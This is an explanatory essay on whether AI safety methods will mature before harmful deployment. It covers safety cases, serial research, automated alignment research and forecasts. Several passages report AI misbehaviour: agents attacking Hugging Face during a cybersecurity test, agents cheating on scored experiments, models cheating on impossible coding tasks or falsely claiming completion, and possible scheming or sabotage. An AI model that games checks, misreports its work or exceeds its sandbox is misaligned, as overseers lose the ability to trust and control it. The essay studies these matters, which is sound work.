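# How assumptions about the time safety methods need shape AI governance priorities

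## What does it mean for safety methods to be ready in time?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether the cause is a malicious user, a fault, or a system that acts against its developer's wishes. Safety methods are techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, testing whether they do, and limiting the harm when they do not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable systems, called frontier models, already use many of these methods. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it for dangerous skills before release, and filter both what users send it and what it sends back. Much of the research behind these methods concerns alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend.

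AI systems and safety methods are both improving, but nothing guarantees that the methods will keep up. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, thinks they are not keeping up now. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), he called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to implement effective safeguards "a critical challenge". Governments and companies have to choose policies before anyone knows how that gap will change, and much of the disagreement about what they should do comes from different guesses about it.

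### Two uncertain dates

The guesses concern when safety methods will become good enough for the systems they must cover, and when harmful deployment will begin. The time from now until the methods are good enough is their maturation time. Harmful deployment means using an AI system, inside a company or in public, that can cause serious harm which existing safety methods would not prevent. If the methods mature first, the same powerful system may still arrive, but its developer can make it safe.

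Harmful deployment is a narrower idea than the one behind most AI timelines. Those timelines are beliefs, best given as probabilities, about when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. A company can build a very capable system and keep it switched off, or do damage with a less capable one that it guards badly.

The second date doesn't have to be a launch date either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and it also allows for decisions about a developer's internal use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, needs them during development as well. OpenAI gained more reason to worry about the early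 stages in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it concluded that sandboxing, or running a model in a sealed-off computing environment, cannot be the only thing that contains a highly capable model.

What governments can do depends on whether safety methods mature before a dangerous system comes into use. If the methods mature first, governments only have to make sure that developers use them, through standards, audits and penalties. If the dangerous system comes first, regulators have no finished method to require and must restrict access, layer the partial safeguards that exist, or hold the system back. Preparing for the wrong order is harmful in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures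 that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a procedure for comparing when safety methods will be ready with when powerful systems will arrive. It is designed for a centralised project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. The project would collect evidence on how hard alignment is, for instance by tracking whether methods for reducing deception keep working as models grow. It would then forecast whether it was on course to align powerful systems before they arrived, and could halt if the forecast was bad. The procedure is sensible but incomplete, because it needs a test for when alignment has succeeded and researchers have not agreed on one.

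### No agreed standard of maturity

In its weakest sense, "mature" can mean that a safeguard is useful on today's models, and several safeguards are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, and finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to. These attacks still succeed fairly often, and a user can sometimes get forbidden help by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Developers respond by combining defences, adding an input filter, an output filter and a monitor to a model trained to refuse such requests.

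In a much stronger sense, being ready means having a justified argument that a far more capable system is safe, which engineers call a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan of researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case that a developer could make for misuse. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. In a red-teamed case, the model has the skill, but specialists playing the attacker have tried hard to get past the safeguards, without success. Neither case carries over automatically to the next model. An inability case lapses once a model acquires the skill, and a red team's failure to break in is evidence about the particular model, safeguards and amount of effort involved in that test.

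Success in the weak sense may therefore be little evidence of success in the strong sense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that most current alignment techniques, including the common one of training a model on human ratings of its answers, should be expected to work only over a limited range of capability, and that decisive evidence about what happens beyond that range cannot exist until someone builds the systems. Shah and colleagues offer a partial answer, which assumes that capability will not jump sharply for a given increase in computing power and research effort. If that is right, developers can test their methods on each new generation of systems and need to prepare only for the next several steps in scale, leaving arbitrarily powerful systems for later. On this view, maturity is a condition that developers have to meet repeatedly. Much depends on the continuity assumption,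 and the Google DeepMind team itself says that a single step from chatbots to a system able to replace all human economic activity would very likely expose a major problem the team had not foreseen.

Even the form a safety case should take is in dispute. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for borrowing the name without much of the practice. In the established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly begin when a finished model is about to be deployed, and rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it, with testing as one step among many. If the paper is right, a developer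 cannot make a system's safety case mature with a good round of tests at the end, because part of the evidence has to come from choices made before training.

Whether safety methods are ready also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical thresholds, while the safety frameworks that AI companies publish typically do not. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggested that one might count alignment as solved once the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably permanent) from the arrival of superintelligent AI had fallen to a low figure such as 1 in 1,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in "nines". A success probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine, 99.99% is four, and McAleese's threshold is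 three. Each added nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. Some number of nines is enough for ordinary risks, but a permanent catastrophe must not happen even once, so Hendrycks and Mazeika want developers to keep adding nines, which, taken literally, means the work has no finishing date.

OpenAI's recent statements suggest that the industry has not settled the question either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's hope that international standards can create "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", which suggests that such baselines do not yet exist. On 30 November, OpenAI asked developers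 to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what a model does, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on developers a week earlier to agree on shared measures.

Two people can agree on every fact about the state of research and still disagree by many years about when safety methods will be mature, because one wants filters that work most of the time and the other wants a defensible case that a system nobody has built yet will be safe. Anyone estimating maturation time therefore needs to say which standard they are using.

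### Patient work, urgent measures and pauses

Prevention-oriented work consists of research, standards and institutions that take years to produce results and that people hope to have in place before harmful deployment. One example is tools for verifying that a model has a particular safety property. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tools can support higher-confidence assurances than ordinary testing, but current ones rely on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice. Some prevention-oriented research is also serial, meaning its steps must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it much.

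An urgent intervention can take effect within months, using methods and powers that already exist. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. This did not require a new science of safety, and no one claimed that the safeguards were perfect.

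A delay measure is an urgent intervention that postpones dangerous development so that safety work can finish. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He was talking about lead time, the period by which the leading developer or country is ahead and which it could use for safety work before a rival overtakes it.

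A company can order a pause this week, but the benefit comes from the safety work people do during it. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, it said it had used the time to harden and attack-test its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Two weeks without such work would have delayed the danger but not reduced it. A pause is therefore both urgent and preventive, so governments are not simply choosing between patience and emergency action. Someone who asks for a pause is usually relying on safety research, and has to believe that researchers can make good use of the time.

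A permanent ban differs from a slowdown because no research result would end it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to slow progress "enough for safety to keep up" but rejects stopping altogether, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour research whose results a developer could quickly add to its existing training process. They call this an "anytime" approach. They accept that such methods are imperfect, whereas slower, more theoretical work might have given general guarantees.

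### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the two dates interact. Suppose that harmful deployment will come in 2 years with probability 25%, in 6 years with probability 35%, or in 15 years with probability 40%, unless safety methods are ready before then. Suppose also that the methods will take either 4 or 9 years, with equal probability, and that the two dates are independent.

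| Harmful deployment due in | Probability | If methods take 4 years | If methods take 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 2 years late | 7 years late |
| 6 years | 35% | 2 years early | 3 years late |
| 15 years | 40% | 11 years early | 6 years early |

The methods never arrive first in the two-year case, arrive first half the time in the six-year case, and always arrive first in the fifteen-year case. The probability that they are ready in time is therefore 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.575, or 57.5%. They come too late with probability 42.5%, even though harmful deployment is on average 8.6 years away and the methods take an average of 6.5 years to mature. Comparing only these averages would understate the risk.

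If research takes 40% less time, the methods need 2.4 or 5.4 years. Both figures are below six, so the methods are always ready in the six-year case, and the probability of being ready rises to 0.35 + 0.40 = 75%. They are still not ready in the two-year case. Any saving of more than a third and up to half gives the same 75%. A saving of more than half raises the probability further, because the faster of the two research paths then takes less than two years. Where research steps must be done in sequence, money alone may not save that much time.

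What the faster research achieves depends entirely on which case turns out to be the true one. Leverage is the term for this: how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct. In the example, faster research has all its leverage in the six-year case. In the fifteen-year case the methods were going to be ready anyway, and in the two-year case they still come too late. A safeguard that a company can switch on next year has its main use in the two-year case. (A delay would work on the other date, by moving harmful deployment back.)

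The weakest part of the example is its assumption that when dangerous systems arrive is independent of when safety methods are ready. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and development and so speed up their own improvement. The extreme form of this is an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, but the same systems might also do safety research, so the two dates could move together. They could also move apart if systems that arrive early are so capable that the methods have more to cover. If the probabilities for each date stay the same, the chance of being ready could be anywhere from 40% to 75%, depending on whether the slow or the fast research path coincides with the six-year case. In the two-year case, the methods would be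 late regardless, because even the fast path takes four years.

Funding faster research therefore doesn't remove the need for measures for the near case, or vice versa, but the two do help each other. In the two-year case, a stopgap would have to hold until the methods arrived. At the original pace of research, that means two years or seven, and at the faster pace, about five months or a little under three and a half years.

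## How long might safety methods take to mature?

In the autumn of 2026, companies that build frontier models described their own safety methods as unfinished. In September, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The same month, Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that serious. In November, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while a model is in the research stage, so it depends heavily on isolating the model from the outside world.

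Outsiders can check little of this, but a company has little to gain from inventing a weakness in its own product, so these admissions are easier to believe than its reassurances. The International AI Safety Report 2026 rates everyday safeguards such as content filters more favorably, but those only have to work on today's models.

Safety cases are further behind. Feakins and colleagues call the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, but it is still working on a framework for this. It attributes the difficulty to new complexity that emerges at each level of capability. If that is right, researchers will keep meeting new problems as models become more capable,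 and the time they need will depend partly on how fast the models change.

### Estimates in years

Forecasters regularly ask experts when AI will match human abilities, but comparable surveys on how many more years alignment research will take are very hard to find, and so are individual estimates.

OpenAI gave the best-known figure in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, by July 2027, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the alignment work. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so the original plan was never fully tested.

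Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, suggested in 2022 that safety methods might take much longer. His illustrative model includes research that nobody can finish in less than 25 years, and he thought even that figure was optimistic.

One of these numbers was a corporate target and the other an illustration, so neither deserves much weight as a forecast. The gap between them is still useful because it comes from assumptions we can examine. OpenAI expected AI systems to do much of the research. Soares was thinking of human researchers who must first find the right concepts, and he doubted that hiring more of them would help much. People also disagree about how hard the problem is and how good a method has to be to count as mature.

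### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes scenarios that differ in how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe, and what the company would do in each. It does not estimate how many years safety methods might take to mature.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. The main dangers are misuse and social disruption. | Help bring forward beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to helping policymakers with structural risks |
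| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans. | Collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work, and sound the alarm so that institutions prevent dangerous development |

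The existing techniques Anthropic had in mind were training on human ratings and its own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. In easier versions of the intermediate scenario, developers can make good progress by refining techniques like these. In harder versions, the best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the computations inside a model are doing.

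Each scenario implies a different maturation time. In the optimistic one, the methods that prevent catastrophe are nearly ready. In the intermediate one, they need some number of years, and in the pessimistic one they never arrive. Anyone who gives the pessimistic scenario even a small probability cannot sum up their view as an average time, because the average would be infinite. They can still give the probability that the methods will be good enough by each date, such as 20% now and 80% by 2040, with a 20% chance that they never will be.

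The case for a delay also depends on the scenario. Extra time is wasted if the methods already work, and it achieves nothing lasting if no method can work. It is most valuable when the problem can be solved but the solution takes a long time to develop. Anthropic describes a "near-pessimistic" scenario of this kind, in which the world might halt AI progress while focusing on safety research.

Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour from current models therefore cannot show which scenario is real. Anthropic proposes to keep assuming that the pessimistic scenario may be true until there is sufficient evidence that it is not, but does not say how much evidence would be sufficient.

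The events of 2026 fit the intermediate scenario best, though the evidence is thin. Auditors missed serious misalignment, which counts against the idea that the techniques of 2023 were nearly enough. But when Anthropic looked for causes, it found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, and it suspects that better training environments were responsible. This is consistent with developers being able to make progress by refining their existing methods.

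Anthropic also acknowledges that its research is most likely to make a large difference in intermediate scenarios. This gives the company an interest in those scenarios, so its division of scenarios is more useful for organising disagreement than for judging which scenario is likely.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

People who agree on how much research remains can still disagree about how long it will take. Soares's model shows why. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into pieces that each take one person five years and that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years, and each step in a chain has to wait for the one before.

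Forty researchers would finish in 25 years. Four of them would follow the chains while the other 36 each completed five of the smaller pieces. But 4,000 researchers would also need 25 years. Roughly, the time required is

T = max(L, W / N),

where W is the total work in person-years, N is the number of researchers and L is the length of the longest chain. Below 40 researchers, hiring helps. Above 40, it makes no difference.

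Soares used the model to criticise researchers who speed up both AI capabilities and alignment and defend this by saying that alignment gains more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and their work brings it forward by two years. AGI would then arrive in 24 years, before the 25-year chains are finished, even if the researchers had completed all 900 years of parallel work.

Soares expects long chains of sequential work because he thinks alignment needs new concepts. Many people can study the behavior of existing models in parallel, but theoretical work is harder to divide. He points to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where someone had to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. Fields often build on concepts that are slightly wrong, he argues, and it may take a new generation to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, it will not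 be done in five years, however many people join. He also complains that alignment researchers don't "stack", because talented newcomers tend to start their own research direction instead of adding to someone else's.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the length of the chains, which nobody has measured. If the same 100 person-years consisted of twenty chains of five years, 200 researchers could finish everything in five years. Critics note that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the least divisible kinds of research. Engineering is often much easier to divide, and wartime programmes have shown that more people and money can greatly speed it up. Defenders reply that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem. Many engineers can help once someone has worked out what a solution would look like, but working that out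 may still be slow.

This disagreement is again partly about what counts as mature. A general theory that covers arbitrarily capable systems may well require new concepts. The researchers at Google DeepMind may not need such a theory, because they want methods that work for the next few steps in scale. But they have to finish each round of work before the next generation of models arrives.

If many research directions are independent and only one has to succeed, adding researchers helps even when they never work together, which weakens the complaint about stacking. If each direction has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% with ten directions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 87% with forty. But if each direction takes 25 years to produce results, adding researchers does not make success come sooner.

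*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines the same limit for AI research in general. Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In his model, the pace of progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing that effort up and combining the results.

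Replacing human researchers with AI would relax this limit but not remove it. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination. But some steps in experiments would still have to wait for earlier ones. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

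Faster thinking could shorten the chains themselves. Suppose that 20 of the 25 years in one of Soares's chains go to thinking and five go to waiting for experiments. A researcher who thought ten times as fast would need seven years, two for thinking and five for the experiments. Thinking a thousand times as fast would save less than two more years, because the experiments would still take five.

These limits also apply to the people and machines that make AI more powerful. Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does all AI research. If the technology for dividing up work improves as fast as the supply of research effort, an intelligence explosion can proceed as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly still, progress may speed up once and then continue at a steady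 exponential rate. He does not claim to know which is right, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

The need to do research steps in sequence is bad for safety only if alignment requires longer sequences than capability research does. Soares thinks it does, since capability researchers can make a lot of progress by scaling up and adjusting what already works. This seems plausible but has not been demonstrated. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Running the same experiment on alignment problems would show whether they are harder to divide among agents than capability problems.

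### What automated researchers have achieved

OpenAI's superalignment team, now disbanded, was an early attempt to use AI to do alignment research, and others still take the idea seriously. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks there is a real chance of making it work, but also many ways to fail. He separates empirical research, where experiments give feedback, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument. Empirical research is easier to check, so he hopes to automate it first and use the results to make it safer to automate conceptual research. The plan could fail because the AI systems secretly sabotage the work, because people cannot judge its quality, or because too little time is left to use the results even if everything works.

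The most detailed evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that fix known problems in other models. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, with agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8. The ten problems all had existing public benchmarks and included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model out of refusing.

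For each problem, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model with two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. The agents could read one another's results before trying again, and they continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

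The score measured how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covered. For one benchmark this is

c = (s − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the original model's score, s is its score after training and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks, and a method that left any of them no better than before scored zero overall. This prevented an agent from doing well by fixing one narrow symptom.

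As another precaution, the agents never saw the test questions and did not know that a further benchmark existed. They also could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one, and an AI monitor read their code before each run. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

Agents found methods that worked for each of the ten problems. The leading method for each problem also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods they selected to models up to 4.7 times larger. In automated conversations that tried to provoke bad behaviour, the new models did better than the originals in almost every case.

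Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

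The comparison was unfair to the humans, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as fair. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, which is a large part of how research works. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts on each problem, so it includes some luck, as a human's best of 150 attempts would too.

In a second, more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from ideas the agents chose themselves. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers detected no benefit from an experienced person's suggestion about where to start on problems of this kind.

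The check on general ability was weak. At the study's sample sizes, a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following got worse on all ten problems, and on five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The study therefore rules out a collapse in ability, but some of the safety gains may have come with smaller losses in ability.

The agents also sometimes cheated. The monitors caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, about 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

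A further experiment comes closer to what a developer would need. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. The result is impressive for so few examples, but the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same type of automated audit that produced the score.

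For failures that a benchmark can measure, finding a promising fix may now take only days. This is a good reason to shorten some estimates of maturation time, but not all. Each experiment in the study took half an hour, whereas some failures may only appear when an agent works alone for days. Chen and colleagues expect these failures to need many long runs. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because capability researchers get feedback more easily. If so, automation could speed up both kinds of research and still leave safety further behind.

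### Answers that are hard to check

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of a warning from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system involved is trying to deceive anyone.

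The argument is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Many tasks without clear criteria cause no trouble because people judge them well. For example, nobody can write down exactly what a bus looks like, but people are very good at recognising one. It is much harder to judge how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a stronger one, and experts who try may all be wrong in the same direction.

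Alignment raises many questions like this because researchers cannot safely test what they most want to know. They can measure a model's mathematical ability with a mathematics test, but to find out whether a powerful system would betray its users, they would have to give it the opportunity. Instead they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave, and then judge what the results mean for the real system.

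Combining the results is a further difficulty, even if every individual experiment is correct. In an example with invented numbers, a model is equally likely to be honest or to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. An honest model passes each of ten tests, while a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has only a 1 in 1,025 chance of being a schemer, or about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all the tests rely on the same false assumption, and that a schemer would then pass every one, the chance that the model is scheming rises to about 9%. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance.

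Human researchers make mistakes like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues think that mistakes made by AI agents doing research will be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors people notice and leave those they miss. Agents built from the same model will also share blind spots, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. As signs that there are already problems, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task 29% of the time. People can still catch most of these errors, but the tasks are getting harder.

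Science has usually corrected its errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory showed otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but point out that the correction came from testing the idea against the world. An overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system, and there might be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards. Their objection is weaker if capability grows without sharp jumps, as Shah and colleagues assume, because small and harmless versions of a problem could then appear first.

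More optimistic researchers hope that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check. They point out that models already write well, even though there is no formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people are reliable judges of writing, so the models had good feedback to learn from. Where human judgement is flawed, good performance on easier tasks does not show that the skill has carried over. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over, an approach Carlsmith has discussed, or some way to check the hard task directly.

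Scalable oversight is an attempt to make that direct check possible. Its methods help people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge alone, often by breaking a large question into smaller ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same assumptions. The methods could still be useful, as long as each small question is easier to judge than the large one.

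AI can also help to develop these methods. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), had agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in scalable oversight. People had already supplied a measure of success for the agents to improve. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. This keeps people in charge of the judgements that matter most, but it also limits progress to the speed at which people can turn vague worries into good tests, because agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

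In Soares's model, this would mean that agents quickly finish the 900 person-years of divisible work but make almost no progress on the chains of conceptual research. Researchers can begin to test whether agents can shorten those chains too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research projects that humans finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the right answer exists but the agents have not seen it. They also suggest testing whether a proposed oversight method brings non-experts closer to experts' answers on questions that only experts can judge. Good results would justify shorter estimates for work that people can eventually check, but they would be weaker evidence about systems more capable than any expert, because no one could supply the right answer.

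## How soon could harmful deployment come, and has it begun?

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will match some human ability, and hardly anyone directly forecasts when harmful deployment will start. The predicted dates run from 2027 to the next century, depending on the event. Some researchers think the harm had already begun by 2023.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people often confuse. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between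 states on a large scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The gaps between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because software can spread over existing networks. A very capable system might also help speed up its own adoption, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that future gaps will be as long.

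Which event matters depends on the policy. A government can wait for signs of change in the labour market before it adjusts its training programmes. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to capability instead, because a dangerous ability can do damage before many people have access to it. A system could also be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology without meeting any definition of AGI.

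Confusion about these events affects policy advice. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues draw useful distinctions but offer no new evidence about dates. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The report discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of the questions explains this 69-year gap better than the time needed for economic deployment, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to wording in their methods chapter, but in their summary they say that the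 later milestone also requires economic deployment. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the gap is mainly evidence that answers to such questions are unreliable.

### What current forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies rapidly automate their own research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast a milestone they call the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

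The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. In the survey behind its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

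Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, uses its own criteria for AGI, which Sarma and colleagues consider less demanding than many definitions.

| Forecaster | Event | Must the system be on sale? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | No | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | No | Median mid-2030 |
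| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | No | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Yes | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Yes | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
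| Metaculus users, early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | AGI under the website's criteria | Depends on the question | Median about 2033 |

The expert panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, so the chance of AGI passes 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

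The panel may underestimate near-term progress. Its median expert also predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be those that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached 3.1 hours. This is little evidence about 2050, but it is a reason to be wary of the panel's later dates for near-term milestones.

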